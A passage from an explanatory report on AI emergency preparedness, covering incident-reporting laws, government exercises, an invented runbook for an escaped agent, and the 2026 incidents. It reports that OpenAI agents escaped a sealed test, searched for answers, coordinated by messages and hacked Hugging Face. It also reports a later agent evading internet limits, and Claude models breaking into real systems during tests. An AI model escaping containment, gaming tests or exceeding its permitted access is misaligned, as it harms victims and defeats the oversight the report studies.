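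The Treasury and South Korea also had an alternative when the first idea failed. The Treasury dropped its preferred remedy within days because the same list included another, and South Korea's procedure allowed for the possibility that the disease was unknown. Britain had a detailed plan for only one scenario. This is a reason to prepare for more than one crisis, as the "February 2020" memo suggests.

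Practice also matters, if the people who practise are the ones who will do the work. In the primary-care trial, teams took a median of 186 seconds to give oxygen in their first emergency and 96 seconds in their second, which suggests they learned something from a single attempt.

Finally, somebody has to check that the gaps an exercise reveals get filled. Hallett wants each British government to publish its findings within three months of a pandemic exercise, and an action plan with specific steps within six. She also wants every report and plan kept in one online archive that everybody involved in emergency planning can use. Under those rules, the agencies in the Hurricane Pam exercise would have had to say by January 2005, seven months before Hurricane Katrina, who would provide the buses.

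## What plans exist for sudden AI events, and do they need a date?

By the end of 2026, California and the European Union required developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, and China had issued guidelines for handling AI emergencies. Most plans for how governments should respond to such reports were still proposals.

### Laws that require a report

California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a working portal, which the public can also use. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Without that rule, officials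 might not learn about a dangerous model until the company released it.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, and companies that don't follow the code must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

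The deadlines below come from a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 and from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares China's rules with those elsewhere.

| Place | What starts the clock | Time to report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A critical safety incident | 15 days | In force |
| California | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In force |
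| New York | A safety incident | 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
| EU | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Voluntary code, binding duty behind it |
| EU | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Voluntary code, binding duty behind it |

Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A second EU reporting duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said the duty would apply from August 2026. But the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members voted 423 to 57 that June to postpone the obligations on high-risk systems. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before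 the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and AI built into products such as machinery has until August 2028. The reporting duty probably has little effect while the other rules for these systems are on hold.

An incident report is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California still has to decide how to sort incident reports by urgency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that reporting laws in California, New York and the EU all assume the office receiving a report can work out who caused the incident, contain it and repair the damage, without giving any office the means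 to do so.

### China's emergency guidelines

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need public monitoring and prevention. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI. They describe ten types of incident and four levels of severity, and set out four phases of work: preparing for and preventing incidents, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Chinese officials have used the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so they would not have to learn a new procedure during an AI crisis.

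The guidelines are advice. China's binding rules, which date from August 2023, require companies to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues think the existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to make developers test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of dangerous ability. Their paper is about emergency preparedness, but it focuses mostly on prevention. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes.

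### Proposals for governments

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Wasil, Smith and colleagues, already contained much of what institutes now recommend. The paper examined how the US government would cope if an AI system escaped human control, a foreign actor stole a powerful model, or people used a public model to develop biological weapons. It recommended a hotline staffed by AI experts, regular drills, clear roles for each agency, and triggers for activating emergency plans.

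A year later, the research organisation RAND studied "loss of control", in which people fail to constrain an autonomous AI system and it causes unintended harm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs, and that developers practise their escalation procedures. It also suggested mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection, both of which California now has.

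The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has proposed a scale with five levels of severity. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. This is the right question, but officials may not know the answer until they have tried.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, tailors its advice to an administration that dislikes regulation. It recommends that the government get better at noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, lead on AI risks across agencies. The paper calls for contingency plans, regular exercises with AI companies, and a review after every significant incident.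 It also advises officials to work out now how to make testing and information-sharing compulsory, with the failure of voluntary arrangements as the trigger.

In August 2026, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly and report to one accountable person in the White House (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, 2026). The federal government still had no such body at the time. The council would need no new agency or law, so a president could set it up quickly.

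In November, California officials went further, recommending wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Legislators have yet to pass these recommendations, which grew out of an order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued in September amid alarm about rogue AI agents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The return of a failed proposal after a shock is much what Kingdon would have expected.

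*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were also rehearsing the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, and many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises but said it did not consider the scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that politicians consider after a disaster. Safety groups that plan to brief Congress in a crisis will probably find that the companies have already briefed members.

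### Who would coordinate a response?

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the whole field has put too little effort into coordinating a response. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to hold back dangerous models that lack safeguards. But each company's policy covers only that company, so a cloud provider or a power company can't tell from it what anyone else will do if the safeguards fail. These organisations would have their most important conversations for the first time during a crisis.

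Mengesha thinks this neglect has an economic cause. Everybody benefits if a company keeps people and plans ready for an emergency, but the company alone pays for them. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, since a published plan gives them less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Other fields have addressed this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must notify others of certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for nuclear incidents, so governments don't have to argue about terms during an accident.

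Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses to sudden AI events. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to make itself more capable. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file their planned response, what would trigger it and the resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps. Such a registry could have exposed the confusion over who would provide the New Orleans buses. To discourage empty promises, companies might have to post a bond and lose it if they failed to act.

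Companies could still file vague plans, and no government has yet agreed to run such a registry. Mengesha accepts that prevention is the best investment against threats to human survival. The argument is about where some extra effort would do the most good. It is based on a reading of existing policies and includes no figures for spending or staff.

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* made a similar complaint about research on loss of control, but it also identified a limit to response plans. They can help when regaining control would be extremely costly, but not when it would be impossible, so people have to work beforehand to keep control recoverable. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover should therefore put most of their effort into prevention. People who expect weaker systems to cause serious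 trouble first have more use for a response plan.

The second group has growing support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expects advanced AI to cause some incidents even with safeguards, but warns that unknown incidents are hard to prepare for. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) called for companies and countries to report and respond to incidents jointly, and suggested learning from multinational health exercises.

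To find out what governments would need, Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things a government might have to do in a crisis and rated 13 of them against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and seizures of power. They chose varied scenarios because planners tend to overprepare for whatever worries them at the time. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning were about terrorism.

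The researchers judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities once a crisis had begun. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a government that had only half might accomplish very little. The ability to coordinate ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The researchers made these ratings themselves, with at most two people rating each capability, and they say they consider the results tentative. But their main recommendation, that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis before it happens, does not depend much on the ratings.

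### What officials did in rehearsals

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers in a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The second half was set a week later, when participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, for no known reason.

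Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to discourage a move against Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because they could hardly do both, they wanted much faster ways of tracing an attack. The concern was realistic, because OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents attacking Hugging Face in 2026 were its own.

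Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Participants also wanted a private channel to China, backup communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised, and a way to work with companies to shut down selected systems they run. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the response.

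RAND's table of participants adds up to 50 people, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the officials took part in the fourth run, so the first three runs show more about how experts would advise a government than about how officials would behave.

The European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded and promoted an AI model called FlowGPT, which criminals were now using for cyberattacks. To act against the developer, ministers would have to admit a mistake and damage a national champion. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

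Participants spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis because nobody had set a threshold in advance. They also had no assessment of which government systems and infrastructure were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning.

Exercises are a good way to find gaps in a plan, even when the scenario is unrealistic. If officials can't say who may order a shutdown during an exercise, they probably won't know during a real attack either. But an exercise can't show that a plan will work, because the organisers decide what happens next and nobody has to switch off a real power station. When participants ask for a way to trace attacks within hours, their request doesn't show that anyone can build one.

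Even a very realistic exercise gives only limited evidence that a plan will work. A plan that would fail in 30% of real crises would still pass four independent exercises about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). Four runs of the same scenario are even weaker evidence, since a plan may suit one crisis and fail in another.

RAND intends to give future groups some of the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, or a draft playbook to criticise. If it randomly assigned groups to play with or without the playbook, the comparison would resemble the trial of surgical checklists. It would still measure how well people make decisions in a conversation, not whether those decisions would stop an AI.

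### Triggers and dates

A plan can tell people to act by a certain date or after a certain event, called a trigger. An AI company uses a trigger when it promises to add safeguards once a model passes a test of dangerous ability. So does a law that gives developers 24 hours to report an incident. Triggers are useful because people can agree on them without agreeing about timelines. Kokotajlo and Erdil could sign the same plan for a rogue AI agent, although their median forecasts are years apart.

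A date has the advantage that nobody can dispute when it has arrived, while people may argue for weeks about whether an event counts as a trigger. AI companies also set different thresholds for dangerous abilities, and outsiders can't reliably check whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha cites climate cooperation experiments in which people stopped contributing to prevent a disaster when they were unsure where the danger point lay. Competition can weaken a trigger too. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy has since February 2026 made any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do.

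Some triggers need no human decision. Gruetzemacher compares them to automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, and recommends them for accidents in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. If an AI is deliberately working against its operators, Gruetzemacher thinks officials should authorise each step, because the AI may adapt to the response. Companies and regulators could set up automatic halts now without much political difficulty. Drastic steps such as cutting off power are harder to authorise, and officials will be more willing to take them if food suppliers and other essential services have backups.

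A trigger's main weakness is that it may come too late. A company can stop an agent within minutes of an alarm, but a government can't hire a team of experts or pass a law in that time.

### A runbook for an agent that gets out

Suppose an AI company in California is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into another firm's computers and damages them. The runbook below is invented, but most of its steps come from the laws and proposals above.

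The plan takes effect when there is credible evidence that one of the company's agents has entered or altered a system without the owner's permission. Staff don't have to know why the agent did it or how bad the damage is. A phone call from the victim is enough, because the victim may notice before the company does.

| When | Who acts | What they do | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
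| First hour | The company's duty officer | Stops this agent and similar ones, saves all records, calls the victim and the cloud provider | Written authority to act without asking an executive, a phone list, backup communications |
| First three days | The company's incident lead | Reports to the authorities, tells other AI developers what to look for | Report forms, legal advice on each deadline, an agreement to share information |
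| First three days | The lead government agency | Judges how serious the incident is, warns exposed organisations, contacts other governments | A named lead, severity levels, technical staff, contacts abroad |
| First month | Independent investigators | Establish the cause and check the company's account | A legal right to see the records |
| First month | The company and the lead agency | Decide whether the agent may run again, and on what conditions | Criteria written before the incident, legal power to refuse |
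| First month | Legislators | Decide whether the law needs to change | Draft proposals |

In the first hour, the duty officer takes only steps that make sense whatever the cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks incident playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among the measures it considers, lists options such as withdrawing access to a model, limiting what agents can do, and going back to a version known to be safe. If the alarm was false, the company loses a few hours of work, so the duty officer should not have to wait for an executive who may be worried about a product launch.

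What happens over the next three days depends on the damage. If someone could die, California gives the company 24 hours to report the incident. If the agent has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the EU's code allows two days. If there is no immediate danger, California allows 15 days, but the company should report much sooner, because other developers may be running similar agents. The lead agency then has to judge whether people can still reverse the situation. If the agent has copied itself to computers elsewhere, its developer can't stop it alone, and the agency will need legal powers over the companies that own those computers.

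During the first month, investigators need the records that the duty officer saved. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) attributes the agent incidents of 2026 partly to poor coordination among the organisations responsible. It calls for a designated authority, preserved evidence and agreed terms for independent access. Without these, everyone outside the company has to rely on its version of events, as officials did in the European exercises.

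The company and the agency also have to decide when to restart the agent. They should write down the conditions for restarting it beforehand, since by the third week the company will be losing money and most of the public will have lost interest.

### Where dates come back

Companies and governments can prepare for the first hour of this runbook without forecasting when AGI will arrive. A company can choose a duty officer, write the phone list and arrange backup communications this month, all of which will also help with ordinary cyberattacks. A government can name a lead agency. Mengesha and colleagues think this would cost relatively little.

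The later steps depend on things that take longer to build. New York's governor signed the state's reporting law in December 2025, but it does not apply until January 2027. The EU passed its rules for high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed the main deadline by 16 months, partly because technical standards were not ready, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Government agencies need time to recruit experts, most of whom work for AI companies, and agreements with other countries can take years. If the trigger comes before these things exist, nobody will be able to carry out the steps in the runbook that depend on them.

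Suppose a response team would cost 10 units a year to run and prevent 200 units of damage in a crisis. It is worth having in any year when the chance of a crisis is above 5%. If the team takes two years to build, a government deciding in 2027 needs an estimate for 2029. If it expects the chance to pass 5% in 2029, it should start building in 2027, even if the chance that year is 2%. If it expects that in 2035, it can wait until 2033. A trigger could replace the forecast only if it came at least two years before the danger.

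Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, according to Mengesha and colleagues. If officials began preparing only when a risk entered the assessment, a response capability that took three years to build would be a year late.

The EU's code of practice asks developers to estimate when they will build models that exceed their highest existing risk level, so that authorities can prepare. Such an estimate is a timeline for a specific dangerous ability, and it is more useful to an emergency planner than a date for AGI. The method that Mengesha and colleagues propose includes no such estimate. It helps a government decide what capabilities to have, but not when to start paying for them, a limit they acknowledge.

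### Which changes come first

Planners also have to guess what the world will be like when the crisis comes. Lizka, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks people often imagine very advanced AI arriving in a world otherwise like today's. Earlier AI systems may have transformed the world by then, and preparations made for today's world could be almost useless. Lizka therefore thinks working out which AI changes will come first is at least as important as improving timeline estimates, which get much more attention.

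The order of events could change the runbook a good deal. If AI agents already do most of a company's research, stopping all similar agents might halt the whole company, and few duty officers would dare to do that without very clear authority. If AI has already put many people out of work, legislators may be ready to pass much stronger laws than anyone has drafted. If AI has made cyberattacks common, the lead agency may be busy with several other emergencies when the company calls.

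People who disagree about when AI events will happen can still agree on their order. Someone with a median of 2028 and someone with a median of 2040 might both expect damaging AI cyberattacks before an AI escapes human control. Mengesha and colleagues rated existing institutions as able to improvise part of the response to cyberattacks and biological threats, but less able to handle loss of control. If loss of control comes first, governments will face it without the practice they would have gained from responding to cyberattacks, the easier problem.

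Lizka admits that predictions about the order will be partly wrong. Knowing the order also isn't enough to tell whether it is a good one. Lizka and two co-authors are interested in a world where AI first improves how people reason and make decisions. A commenter pointed out that an authoritarian government might get such tools first and use them to make its power permanent, and Lizka agreed that it matters who gets access first. A planner can allow for some of this uncertainty by walking through the same runbook under two or three orders and looking for steps that fail in one of them.

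## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about preparation?

In July 2026 OpenAI faced almost the same emergency as the company in the invented runbook. During a test of hacking skill, AI agents that should have had no internet access got online, searched for the answers, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. On July 21 OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

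The two companies have published enough for outsiders to follow the response almost day by day, but most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that three outside researchers spent at OpenAI studying what the agents did, but it stops at July 13. We depend on OpenAI and the advisers it hired for an account of what its staff did after that.

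### What OpenAI's staff noticed

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Its staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission | One team saw it, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not know what it meant |
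| June 27 | Suspicious scanning of the research network, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | A crashed server, with evidence that somebody had taken it over | Took it offline, closed the known holes, and let hacking tests resume on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
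| July 19–20 | Unusual activity on internal accounts | Stopped the test, found stolen Hugging Face credentials and called the company |

Agents had internet access again on July 8. They began breaking into outside services on July 9 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

Letting the test continue on June 27 looks worse now than it probably did then. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like a hacker, so the staff on call had to judge whether the test was working normally. OpenAI began to define which kinds of agent behaviour require which response only after the attack. The invented runbook's trigger, an agent entering or altering a system without permission, would have stopped the test by July 5 if it covered OpenAI's own servers.

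Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Responders had linked the June scanning to agents passing messages, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. So OpenAI treated the crash as a security fault, repairing the server and reporting a flaw to the software's maker. That was the right response to a security fault, but an alignment researcher might have asked why agents with separate tasks were cooperating.

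### What OpenAI had anticipated

OpenAI had foreseen that a model that can hack might get out, so it ran the test in a sealed environment. It already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also required extra safeguards during development for any model that reached "Critical", the framework's highest level of dangerous ability.

But OpenAI had paid less attention to unreleased research models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models, and only in some cases those used internally. OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly in coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It ran without the usual safeguards during the test because researchers wanted to measure everything it could do.

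Specialists did not predict this particular attack either. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three outside investigators calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. As in Brundage's time at OpenAI, people at the company had correctly predicted the general direction, but they could not tell from that which alert in June was the important one.

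### Hugging Face's unexpected obstacle

Hugging Face's security team used AI to work out what the attackers had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this cut days of work to hours. The team first sent its logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

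The team switched to GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. According to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the switch drew even more attention than the break-in. Hugging Face had not expected the problem, though an afternoon's rehearsal with logs from an old attack would probably have revealed it. It now advises other companies to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident", SC Media reported.

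A ban on open models, which one reader of the "February 2020" memo expected after a wave of AI hacking, would have removed the tool Hugging Face ended up using. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for wide access, but it is only one case, and commercial providers could solve the same problem by approving security teams in advance. Anyone drafting a ban should first find out which defenders would lose a tool they need.

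For several days the two companies investigated the same attack without knowing it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 because it thought it might be a victim. On July 20 the companies compared the stolen credentials and found that they matched. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so a fuller conversation on July 17 might have revealed the connection three days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended on July 13. But agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, which an earlier discovery could have prevented.

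OpenAI told the public within a day of learning that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, but it took longer to publish the details. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first announcement and promised more, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page report on August 26, and the outside investigators published 91 pages the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

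### Did anybody's runbook help?

The "February 2020" memo circulated privately before the Hugging Face attack. When posting it publicly, its author added that some people had found planning inspired by it "very helpful" for what he or she called the smaller-scale response to the attack.

This is the only direct report that crisis planning of this kind helped anyone in July, and it is very weak evidence. The author was repeating what others had said and gave no names, numbers or examples. People who like a memo are more likely to contact its author than people who ignore it. "Helpful" could mean that a group briefed a senator on the first day, or only that its staff felt calmer. Nobody compared these groups with similar ones that had made no plans.

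The author could make the claim much easier to check by asking each group what it did in the first week, which of those tasks it had written down beforehand, and what it had to improvise. The answers would not prove that planning improved policy, but other organisations could learn from them which parts of a runbook people use.

### New rules and their first test

OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the tests. It halted the hacking tests on July 20, and by July 23 it had shut down all known work involving that family of research models. It ended all training and use of the main model on July 25, but on July 29 staff found and shut down one more version from the same family. The duty officer in the invented runbook stops "this agent and similar ones" in the first hour, which assumes the company has a list of similar agents.

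On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the company's first pause for safety reasons. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because it had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. The company had already committed in its written framework to act at that point, and it followed through even though this delayed its most valuable work.

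OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also introduced a rule for alerts. When monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an urgent call. If they can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The on-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. This change should make it much harder to dismiss an ambiguous alert.

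The extra monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring after learning what this attack looked like, and a new attack would be harder to catch.

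In a new incident on September 20, an agent in training got past the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for this work, an evidence-backed argument that it was safe enough to continue. The company admitted that the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch also failed.

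OpenAI stopped the affected run, and on September 25 it announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. The same day it disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. In one case, agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. The agencies found no sign that the agents had obtained anything secret (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But the public heard of these events only weeks or months after they happened.

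OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing whether they can get out of the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists several ways they found, including escapes from reinforced sandboxes, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. This is a more demanding rehearsal than a tabletop exercise because real models carry out the attacks, and staff can fix each weakness and run the test again.

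OpenAI has also replaced its method for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all research work involving its models and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system breaks down, output stops as well. The system would have helped in late July, when staff were still finding copies, but not on June 27, when the failure was that nobody decided to stop the test.

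To improve that part, OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing response plan. The procedure specifies which teams must take part and who may pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. If staff use it, a team that sees agents leaving each other messages will at least know where to report this.

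OpenAI set all these rules itself and can change them. Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic told Axios in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) it judged the behaviour misaligned. A misconfiguration had connected those models to the internet while they were told they were in a simulation. Both companies had relied on a barrier that was weaker than they thought.

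### Did a policy window open?

In September, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, chatbots for young people, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills.

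These bills fit Kingdon's account of policy windows well. Lawmakers had introduced two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, in early 2025, and the legislature had passed all four by the time OpenAI endorsed them. After the attack, their supporters did not have to write anything; they needed the governor's signature and had just won a powerful company's support.

It is less clear that the attack changed OpenAI's position. Lehane attributed the new endorsements to a recent jump in what AI could do. He also mentioned Astra and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution". Jacob Coxon's resignation added to the pressure that month. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to support rules. It preferred one national standard to many state laws, and it wanted that standard to leave open models largely alone.

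Lehane made one proposal that came almost directly from events in July. He wanted companies to notify a victim promptly in writing when one of their models breaks through the victim's security during development or testing. OpenAI had already argued for such a rule in California. So people can develop a simple new idea within weeks of a shock, at least when the incident makes the gap obvious. A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* used the attack to argue for stronger cybersecurity standards for everyone who develops, hosts or uses advanced models.

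Officials also used older ideas, such as the vetoed bill that Governor Newsom partly revived in September. When Cotra, one of the outside investigators, briefed senators that month, she could describe a real event she had just studied, and she had already worked on AI risk for years.

The president was the main obstacle. Officials had noticed the problem and had proposals to choose from, but Donald Trump, who had the most power to act, did not want to. Late that September he and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, but Trump then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Condon reported that Trump thought fears about AI were overblown. The agreement with China could still prove useful, because participants in RAND's exercises had asked for this kind of channel.

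Readers of the "February 2020" memo disagreed about whether this was the moment it had told them to prepare for. One asked whether the window for action might already be open. Another thought people could do more than they realised, but said a real window would look like the 1929 crash or the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, after which the government was willing to mobilise on a huge scale. Nothing like that happened in 2026. The attack did little lasting damage and didn't force most people to change their plans.

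The incidents created a limited opportunity for policy change, enough for nearly finished state bills, hearings, and voluntary changes at the companies. Proposals for a permanent ban on superintelligence or a new cabinet department got attention but did not come close to becoming law. A group that had spent two years on a modest Californian bill benefited in September, when a group that had prepared only for a national emergency would have had little to do.

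### The cryptography findings

At the end of November, another AI surprise went more smoothly. Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper described a new attack and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The attack is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems far faster than experts had thought possible.

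Readers had expert assessments to help them judge how worried to be. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break the two main American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. Three days after Anthropic published its findings, the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed them and remained confident in its standards.

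Some of this must have been arranged before publication. Anthropic's papers came out on November 30 and the panel's assessment is also from November, so the cryptographers either had the results early or assessed a major discovery within hours. People in computer security have long shared weaknesses with specialists before announcing them, as OpenAI did in July when it reported the server flaw to the software's maker. We can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic had planned for a panel before its model found anything.

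The most valuable preparation began much earlier, in 2016, when NIST started looking for codes that could resist quantum computers. Nobody then had a machine that could break the existing codes, and NIST published the first new standards in 2024. It was mainly preparing for better quantum computers, but it also chose backups that rely on different mathematics, in case somebody found a weakness in lattices. Those backups would be useful whoever found the weakness, so NIST did not need to predict that an AI system would find it.

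Other parts of the response look improvised. AI had also found weaknesses in codes that people use today, which the companies did not publish. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had to explain that these weaknesses were separate from the lattice papers. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer codes faster, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

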